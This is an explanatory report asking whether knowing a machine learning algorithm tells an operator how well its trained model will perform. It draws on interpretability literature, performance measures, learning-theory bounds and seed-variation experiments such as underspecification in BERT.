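# Explainability and transparency of machine learning models: does knowing the algorithm tell an operator how well the model will perform?

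## What it means to explain an algorithm and to understand a model

Machine learning makes software from examples. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, such as hospital records that show which patients later came back, and runs a learning algorithm on them. The algorithm produces a trained model, which is a function that turns a new case into a prediction. The developer chooses the model class beforehand, which is the kind of function the algorithm can produce, such as weighted sums, decision trees, or transformers (the large neural networks behind chatbots). During training, the algorithm sets the numbers inside the function, which are called its weights.

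Explainability is the effort to explain to people what AI systems do. People have wanted such explanations for almost as long as AI has existed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research on people who work alongside AI systems, mentions MYCIN, an early medical program whose explanations were essentially a trace of the rules it had applied. A modern neural network may instead have billions of weights and no list of rules to trace.

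An operator uses a model's outputs in a task and must decide when to rely on them. An algorithm is explainable if a person can state and follow its steps. A trained model is understood if a person can predict its behaviour, including its errors, in the conditions of use. A person can explain an algorithm without understanding the model it produces, even when that model is very small. Yet operators often hear that a model is safe to rely on because its algorithm is well understood.

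### Four things an operator may know

Take an invented hospital that wants to flag patients likely to return within thirty days of going home. It uses logistic regression, one of the plainest methods in statistics. The model adds up a score, z, and converts it into a probability, p:

z = −3 + 0.8 × (admissions in the past year) + 0.5 × (1 if the patient takes more than ten medicines, otherwise 0) + 0.03 × (years of age over 60)

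p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A patient of 80 with two earlier admissions and a long list of medicines scores −3 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43. The hospital flags anyone with a probability above 0.3.

A nurse on the ward may know the learning algorithm and the model class. This is textbook knowledge and is the same for every logistic regression. It does not include the fitted values 0.8 and 0.03, which would be different if another hospital ran the same procedure on its own records. Even the sign of a weight can change with the choice of inputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, where the weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

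A nurse who has the weights of a model with four inputs can reproduce any output with a pocket calculator. If the developers switch to a version with 2,000 inputs, many of them ratios and codes built from other fields, the nurse can still look up every weight but has no usable account of why the model flagged a particular patient.

A supplier might instead keep the weights secret and print a reason beside each flag, such as "mainly two admissions in the past year". For the patient above that reason is true, since admissions contribute 1.6 of the 2.7 points added to the starting score. It explains one output, but an operator can't tell from it how many flagged patients come back.

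A model's performance is how well its outputs match the truth on a stated population of cases, by a stated measure. To learn this for a medical model, somebody has to follow up the patients and count how often the outputs were right. Counting requires neither the model's weights nor an explanation of how it works, so a nurse could know how well a model performs without seeing inside it.

### Measuring performance

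Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 patients home and 100 of them return. The model flags 150 of the 1,000, and 60 of those return. A second hospital installs the same model, but only 20 in 1,000 of its patients return.

| Measure | Meaning | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients the model classifies correctly | 87% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | Share of returning patients it flags | 60% | 60% |
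| Specificity | Share of the other patients it leaves unflagged | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who return | 40% | 11% |

Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. Software that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate at the first hospital and 98% accurate at the second. A fifth common measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returns has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

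Developers usually obtain such figures from a held-out test, which measures performance on labelled cases kept out of training. The figures carry over only if the cases in use resemble the test cases. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and the second hospital has a mild one. The table even uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both hospitals, though these may change in practice. Nearly nine in ten flags at the second hospital are false alarms, although the model's weights and printed reasons are the same as at the first.

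A held-out test can also miss a flaw that the test data share with the training data. In the journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that calls every orange object a basketball would do well on held-out photographs from the same set, but badly in a greengrocer's, where some of the produce is orange.

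### Lipton's levels of transparency

Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. He divided their claims into those about transparency, or how the model works, and those about post hoc explanation, in which the model or a separate method explains an output after the fact.

Lipton describes transparency at three levels. At the level of the whole model he calls it simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The four-weight formula is simulatable but the version with 2,000 inputs is not, although both are logistic regressions. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The word "simulatability" is now also used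 more loosely for how well a person or another model can predict a model's output, and this report uses it that way from here on.

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning. An input such as "years of age over 60" meets this standard, unlike an anonymous code. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of neural networks, so a developer who chooses a linear model for its simplicity may lose decomposability.

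Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, we can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but deep learning has no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only training, and it holds even when the data are bad. If a clerk shuffled the outcome column in the hospital's records, logistic regression would still settle on its one best set of weights, but they would be worthless for prediction. An operator who knows only that the model is a logistic regression has this level of transparency and neither of the others.

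FICO, the American credit-scoring company, named interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Lipton points out that borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending, which does not make them more likely to repay. If enough borrowers do this, he argues, the score may lose its predictive power, and using logistic regression does not prevent that.

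Post hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases. One common kind, the feature attribution, scores each input by its contribution to one output. Developers can add a post hoc explanation to an opaque model without giving up performance, but the explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually determined the output. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He adds that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, and that the reasons people give for their own decisions may also be post hoc.

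### The same word in human factors

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "transparency" in a different sense. The National Academies committee, which wrote largely with military operators in mind, adopts a 2003 definition, "the understandability and predictability of the system". It distinguishes display transparency, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation afterward. The committee expects that operators under time pressure will base their decisions on the display, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental picture of the system for next time.

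Its list of what an operator needs to know includes the system's capabilities and limits, whether it can handle the present situation, how it might err, and how uncertain its assessments are. Some of the research it cites adds how reliable the system generally is at the task. Most of this is knowledge of performance, and none of it requires examining the model's weights.

So a model whose workings are hidden, but which has a good test record and an accurate display of its uncertainty, could count as fairly transparent in human factors and as opaque in machine learning. A printed formula that nobody has tested would count as transparent in machine learning but not in human factors. Experiments on transparency also differ in which meaning they use. Mercado and colleagues, whose 2016 study the committee cites, varied how much of a software agent's reasoning and uncertainty appeared on a display,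 and found that people became better at rejecting its bad advice when the display showed more. Researchers who show people the coefficients of an apartment-price model also say they are testing transparency. If one group reports that transparency helps operators and another reports that it does not, their findings may not conflict.

In *On Transparency of Machine Learning Models*, Zhou and Kantarcioglu argue that a chain of reasoning shows how a model reached a decision but not whether its decisions are accurate or reliable. They would call a model transparent only if it comes with evidence on both how it reaches decisions and how good those decisions are. A more practical, neutral usage defines transparency as how much of a model's form, weights, data and test record a person can see. This definition leaves open what the person can do with that information.

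NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it, explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in light of its purpose. NIST matches these to the questions "what happened", "how" and "why", respectively. It treats accuracy separately, under validity and reliability, and calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. It notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, and that accuracy is hard to establish for an opaque one. These definitions come from version 1.0 of NIST's risk framework. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026.

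### Interpretable and secret

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, deliberately separate interpretability from transparency. Their main example is lending. American law entitles a rejected applicant to a specific reason, but a lender that reveals too much with each reason risks having its model copied, because a rival can submit made-up applications, collect the answers and train its own model on them.

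The models that Zhong and colleagues use are sets of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. Suppose one rule is "income under 5,000", and the lender tells a 19-year-old that it refused them for "income under 5,000 and age 20 or under". Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because it contains every condition of the rule that applied. But because of the added age condition, the applicant cannot tell what the lender would do with a 40-year-old on the same income. Their method chooses such additions so that each explanation covers as few other cases as possible, and it protected the models well against three simulated attack strategies.

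A model can also be transparent without being predictable. For example, anyone can download the weights of an open language model, but inspecting them does not reveal what mistake the model will make next.

### Reading and testing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case that readable models are the safer choice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She starts from the weakness of post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the model itself, making the black box redundant. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Rudin also shows a heat map of the regions an image classifier relied on, which looks essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". She notes that such maps could be identical even if the model were always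 wrong.

A readable model helps people notice what it leaves out and find errors in its data. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to predict rearrest, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The formula omits the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could see the formula, they could notice the omission and allow for it. In Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team could interpret the results, find errors in the data and correct them.

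Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least where the inputs are already meaningful. Her example is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Its error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and a co-author go further and doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

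This is a strong argument against needless complexity. It is a weaker argument that reading a model reveals how well it performs, because the comparison with COMPAS came from a test. Anyone who reads the three rules can see that they will never predict arrest for a 30-year-old with three priors, but how often that prediction is wrong depends on how often such people in Broward County are arrested.

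The rival position is that only testing shows how well a model works. Its premise, which Lipton states without fully endorsing, is that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. The best supporting examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Surgeons had a clear theory of why radical mastectomy should prevent cancer from returning, but clinical trials proved it false. About half the drugs that enter the last phase of trials fail there, whatever the theory behind them.

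People who reason this way want developers to validate a model for one task and operators to use it only for that task. Some of them call a preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues are sceptical of explanations for a related reason. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they argue that the opaque function still makes the decisions and the readable function used to explain them only approximates them.

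Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the "lethal prejudice" charge. They argue in part that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, but this preference does not change either system's error rate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, which experiments can test. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, opposes autonomous black boxes but not every medical system that lacks explanations.

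Both sides of this dispute often cite a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Testing the model on held-out cases from the same records would have confirmed the pattern. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. Defenders of readable models say that a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk will spot the danger at once. Defenders of testing reply that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for triage, which nobody had validated it for.

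The first group is right that reading a model can catch flaws that a held-out test misses. But the doctor spots this flaw because doctors already know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, and would probably miss the same odd weight on an obscure laboratory code. The weight alone does not show how many patients triage would harm, because that also depends on which patients arrive and how staff use the score.

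## What mathematics can say about performance from the algorithm alone

How much harm the pneumonia model would do in triage depends on which patients arrive and what each mistake costs. Statisticians combine these into one number, the expected loss:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here f is the trained model, x is a case, y is its true outcome, and E is the average over the whole population of cases. The loss is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y. For classifiers, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so R(f) is the error rate.

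Operators with different stakes need different loss functions. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling the fire brigade costs 2,000. The alarm should sound whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1 in 1,500. In a house worth 10,000,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000, so an alarm set for the first house would sound too rarely in the second.

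Calculating R(f) requires a trained model f, a loss and a population. Someone who knows only that the algorithm is logistic regression has none of these. The algorithm produces f only when it is run on data, and the population depends on where people use the model.

### One rule in two populations

Even a person who has f in full view still needs the population, as the two hospitals with the same readmission model showed. The effect can be calculated for any rule. Suppose a clinic raises an alarm for a certain infection whenever a patient has a temperature above 38°C and a pulse above 100. Anyone can read and apply this rule. Suppose also that it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its positive predictive value (PPV) follows from these two figures and the prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the infection:

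PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 10% of patients have the infection, the share of the rule's positive results that are correct is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If 1% have it, the same rule's share is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to medical models. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* describes a model that detects a blood cancer with a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 93.9%. Nearly half the patients in its data had the cancer, and 93% of the model's positive results were correct. That share is projected to fall to 43% in a general haematology clinic, where 5% of patients have the cancer, and to 13% in the general population, where 1% of people have it.

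These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but both may change. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* reports on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart recordings. The network detected 58.3% of cases in one collection of recordings, with a specificity of 99.3%, and 99.2% of cases in another, with a specificity of 89.7%.

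### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s limit how much confidence a supplier deserves for using a supposedly better learning algorithm. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarises his own result as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem counts equally.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses oatmeal as an example of a learning problem. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible ways to label all eight. A learning algorithm sees the correct labels for six kinds and has to predict the other two. Four of the 256 labellings match the six labels it has seen, one for each way of labelling the remaining two kinds.

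| Truth about the two unseen kinds | Mistakes if the algorithm predicts "not tasty, tasty" | Mistakes if it predicts "not tasty, not tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Not tasty, tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Tasty, not tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Tasty, tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any prediction averages one mistake in two, whether the algorithm looks for patterns or predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds. The same table applies whatever the first six labels were, so the average error rate over all 256 possible truths is also one half.

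The general proof needs only counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, each label is correct under exactly 1/k of those functions. The average gives equal weight to each possible true function, and the error is measured only on inputs outside the training data so that memorization doesn't improve the score.

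Suppose two scientists test the same list of algorithms on held-out data, and one uses the best performer while the other uses the worst. Wolpert concludes that, averaged over all possible truths, they do equally well.

One reply is that real problems are not a uniform draw from all possible problems. Counting every truth equally means assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justifies this assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that it is false. The labels in real datasets compress well, whereas almost all random datasets are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can reproduce them. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays and advert clicks, into images and gave them to networks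 designed for photographs. Although neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated, the networks learned the tables well enough for the researchers to prove non-trivial limits on their error. The researchers conclude that real problems share a lot of structure, and that one flexible learner biased towards simple answers can handle many of them.

Wolpert accepts that the world is not uniform, but says this alone doesn't show which algorithm to use. In his formula, performance depends on how well the algorithm is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it is used on. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a record of past successes can't show by logic alone which algorithm to use, because guessing which problems come next is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it.

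Goldblum and colleagues have the stronger argument about machine learning in general, since developers have good reason to expect a modern algorithm to learn something useful from most real datasets. But an operator is concerned with one dataset and one ward. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't need a uniform average: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. An operator can't tell from the algorithm's description whether the ward is such a situation.

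They also point out that many standard algorithms are designed to use a model class that someone must supply along with the data. Theory can then justify the algorithm relative to that class.

### A limit from the model class

A developer always knows the training error, the share of training cases that the model gets wrong. It tends to be lower than the error on new cases, because the algorithm picked f for fitting the training cases. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. Similarly, a model class with more varied functions is more likely to contain one that fits the training cases by accident.

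Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured this variety with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the functions in a model class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points on a page in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row. They can't do this with any four points. If the four form a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Lines on a page therefore have a VC dimension of 3, and linear classifiers on 10 features have a VC dimension of 11.

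Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, gives a standard bound that uses this number. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training cases,

R(f) ≤ training error + √(2d ln(em/d) / m) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where d is the VC dimension, m is the number of training cases and e is about 2.718. For d = 11, m = 1,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the first square root is √(22 × 5.51 / 1,000) = 0.348 and the second is √(3.00 / 2,000) = 0.039. The true error can therefore exceed the training error by as much as 0.39. If the model gets 12% of its training cases wrong, the bound guarantees only that its true error is at most 51%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The older form of the bound, which Mohri also gives, allows a gap of 0.76.

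A held-out test avoids the archer problem because f is already fixed when the test begins. Each test case is then like one toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n such tosses can stray. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039, so a model with a test error of 12% has a true error of at most about 16%. The formula does not include d, so the margin is the same for a list of three rules as for a network with a billion weights.

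| Cases | Allowed gap from the model class (training cases, d = 11) | Allowed gap from a held-out test (test cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.387 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.143 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

Hoeffding's margin is also the last term of the VC bound. The other 0.348 comes from fitting and evaluating the model on the same sample, according to Gorriz (2026) in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*. The VC bound has the same value for every population, as *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out, so it has to be large enough for the worst one. For a linear model of this size, the real gap is usually far smaller than 0.39.

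Developers can spoil a held-out test by reusing it. Seldin warns that calling data a "test set" does not make it one. If a team tries 100 models on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, the margin for that model rises from 0.039 to √(ln(100/0.05) / 2,000), or about 0.062. The increase is modest, but calculating it correctly requires the team to disclose all 100 attempts.

A small model class limits the gap between training error and error on new data, but the training error can still be high. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two classes of 361 functions each, one containing straight lines and the other containing lines added to a fixed cubic curve. The two are equally safe from overfitting, but each fits perfectly only when the true function is of its own kind, and fits poorly when it is of the other kind. Learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class but no way to choose between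 these two. An operator who hears that a model is "simple" therefore learns something about how far to trust its training error, but not how large that error is.

The VC bound gives no useful limit on the error rate of large neural networks. Their VC dimension d is typically larger than the number of training cases m, and many can fit even random labels. Once d equals m, the first square root alone is √2, so the bound allows an error rate above 100%.

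*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no formula based only on the model class, the training data and the trained model can estimate the true error accurately for every combination of algorithm and population when the model class is rich relative to the amount of training data. If the number of training cases is at most half the class's VC dimension, any such estimate misses the true error by about an eighth or more in a large share of combinations.

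Knowing the algorithm can help an operator assess performance. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, its training data serve as a held-out test. But the second result from Gastpar and colleagues shows that, for suitably rich classes, if an algorithm learns a certain range of problems well, no formula based on the algorithm and its training data can accurately estimate its performance across all populations.

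This is the closest result in mathematics to a direct "no" to the operator's question, but it rules out only a single formula for all populations. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that researchers look for formulas that suit particular pairs of algorithm and population. They also accept that a held-out test always works, but regard it as a measurement that gives little insight into why a model performs well. Other researchers try to prove accuracy from the weights of one trained network.

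Both the VC bound and Hoeffding's inequality assume that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Neither accounts for distribution shift, so a margin of 0.039 at one hospital is not guaranteed to hold at another. For data collected over time, Seldin suggests a partial check by training on the earlier cases and testing on the later ones. This shows how much performance drops during the period the records cover, but not afterward.

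### What does follow from the algorithm

Knowing the model class settles some questions about performance without any test. Suppose two medicines are each harmful alone, but their harmful effects cancel out when a patient takes both. A linear classifier with one input for each medicine cannot represent this. If the four combinations of taking or not taking each medicine are plotted as the corners of a square, the two harmful ones are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the two safe ones. The classifier must therefore get at least one combination wrong. If all four are equally common, its error rate is at least 25%, however much data the developers collect. They can fix this by adding an input for taking both medicines together.

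Some model classes also restrict the outputs. A logistic regression always gives a probability between 0 and 1. If the weight on past admissions is positive, and no other input depends on admissions, another admission can never lower a patient's score. Developers can guarantee this by forbidding negative weights, and they can put similar constraints on more complex models. A decision tree that predicts hospital bills by averaging past bills can never predict one larger than the largest in its training data. This limit guards against absurdly high predictions, but it also means the tree will underestimate bills if prices rise enough.

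These guarantees concern the shape of f, so they cover errors of a particular kind. Their effect on R(f) depends on whether the true relationship has the same shape. In the pneumonia records, a developer who required that asthma never lower the predicted risk would have made the model safer for triage but probably less accurate on those records.

Convexity guarantees that training a linear model settles on a unique solution. In logistic regression, the training loss forms a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. That point is unique as long as no input duplicates a combination of the others and the inputs don't separate the outcomes perfectly. If the inputs do separate the outcomes perfectly, the weights grow forever. Developers usually prevent both problems with a small penalty on large weights. Two teams with the same data and settings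 will then get the same model, which helps an auditor who wants to reproduce it. Lipton suggests that the guarantee may also give some confidence in systems that retrain themselves on new data. The unique solution may still predict badly, as it would with the shuffled hospital records.

### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking

A more sweeping argument is that nobody can work out what a program will do, so the whole effort is hopeless. This argument is usually based on Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem applies to any property of the function a program computes, such as "never approves a loan for a 17-year-old", that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

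The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the loan property. To find out whether an arbitrary program P ever stops, they could write a new program that runs P and then approves every 17-year-old. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P stops, so running the checker on it would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no perfect checker can exist.

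The theorem does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes. It also depends on programs that may run without limit. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version for recurrent neural networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves, but it treats them as machines with no bound on their computation. Likewise, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that no procedure can reverse engineer every network, but its proof uses networks whose parts can take infinitely many values.

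An ordinary classifier runs for a fixed number of steps on numbers of finite precision. It has finitely many possible inputs, so the question is decidable in principle by trying them all. With ten yes-or-no inputs, this takes 1,024 runs. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades would take 256⁷⁸⁴ runs, a number with 1,889 digits, and no computer will ever finish that many.

Verification software can avoid trying every input by reasoning about whole regions of them at once, but this can still take a very long time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete for general networks and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Additive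 Models Explained* (2025) proves that a similar verification problem is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. These results concern the hardest cases, so software may still verify many particular networks quickly.

A successful verification would be useful to a lender who must never approve a 17-year-old, because the weights alone determine whether the model can approve one. The weights don't determine how many approved borrowers will repay, and even a complete list of the model's outputs, f(x), wouldn't show this, because it wouldn't include the applicants' actual outcomes, y.

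## Experiments that train the same algorithm many times

Researchers can test whether a learning algorithm determines how well its models perform by running it many times. They fix the algorithm and the model class, change one other thing, and measure every trained model on the same cases. If the algorithm determined performance, the models would all be equally good. Some researchers change the labels in the training data. Others keep the data fixed too and change only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In a neural network, the seed typically sets the initial weights and the order of the training cases.

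The seed usually makes no difference to logistic regression because its loss has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the seed affects which of them training reaches.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard image networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. This time there was nothing to learn, since the labels had no connection with the pictures. The researchers expected training to fail or slow down badly, but the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. These results come from networks trained without the usual safeguards against memorization:

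| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The same algorithm, with the same training accuracy, therefore produced a useful classifier from one set of labels and a useless one from the other. On ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect while test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

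The safeguards improved accuracy less than many people had assumed they would. Adding two of them, randomly cropped photographs and a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy from about 86% to 89% when it was trained on true labels.

If the clerk shuffled the outcome column in a hospital's records, a logistic regression with four inputs would fit the shuffled records badly, and a developer would see that from the training error. A large network could fit them perfectly, so its training error would not reveal the shuffling. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Zhang's networks, arguing that the random labels would have caused a high training error if the networks could in effect represent only simple functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that useful limits on such a network's error require facts about the data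 or the trained weights as well as the architecture.

Nobody deploys a model trained on random labels, and a held-out test with correct labels would expose one immediately. The table also shows that the model class matters when the labels are good, since Inception beat the plain network by 33 points. An operator who already knows that the training data are sound can therefore learn something about performance from the name of the architecture, but can't learn from the name whether the data are sound.

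### Alike on the held-out test, different elsewhere

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

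Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentences of the kind used in training. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentences designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A person who knew the algorithm and the data could have predicted a new copy's score on the held-out sentences to within about a percentage point, but could have predicted little about its accuracy on examples with swapped nouns.

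Most of the variation was in one of the six main categories in HANS. The copies behaved fairly consistently on the other five, so the training procedure determined much of their behaviour even on unusual sentences.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar differences in several other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere. The data don't determine which of these models training returns, so the result depends on something arbitrary, such as the seed. The problem in the pneumonia records was different, because any model that fitted the data well would tend to learn the same misleading pattern.

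D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to detect it, probing models on cases chosen to reveal a particular weakness. One model they tested looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained it ten times, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training, and tested the ten resulting models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that sample size alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

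The evidence from a skin-condition model is weaker. Accuracy for some skin types varied more between training runs than overall accuracy did, but sampling noise could explain the difference for most of those types.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and trained each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did well, with ratings that had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how much more similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared these differences with the actual share of women in each profession, and the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. How well a model's ratings matched human ratings barely predicted how much it relied on gender.

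Researchers choose the stress tests, which limits what the results show. HANS was built to defeat shortcuts its designers already suspected, so the range from 0% to 66% doesn't show how often an operator would see a mistake. The test with a new camera represents a more ordinary event in a clinic. D'Amour and colleagues also found that models which did well on one stress test often did no better than average on another, so passing a few tests gives limited assurance about conditions nobody tested. But they think changing only the seed understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices during training.

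Some differences between seeds are measurement noise. Two models with the same true error rate make different mistakes, so one will score better on a small test set by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates the size of this effect, using 1,000 training runs each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of cases. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from differences in the true error rate.

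### Larger models

BERT and the image networks of that period are small by present standards, but work from 2025 and 2026 finds the same pattern in somewhat larger models. Their average performance on familiar material is stable, while their behaviour on unfamiliar material is less stable.

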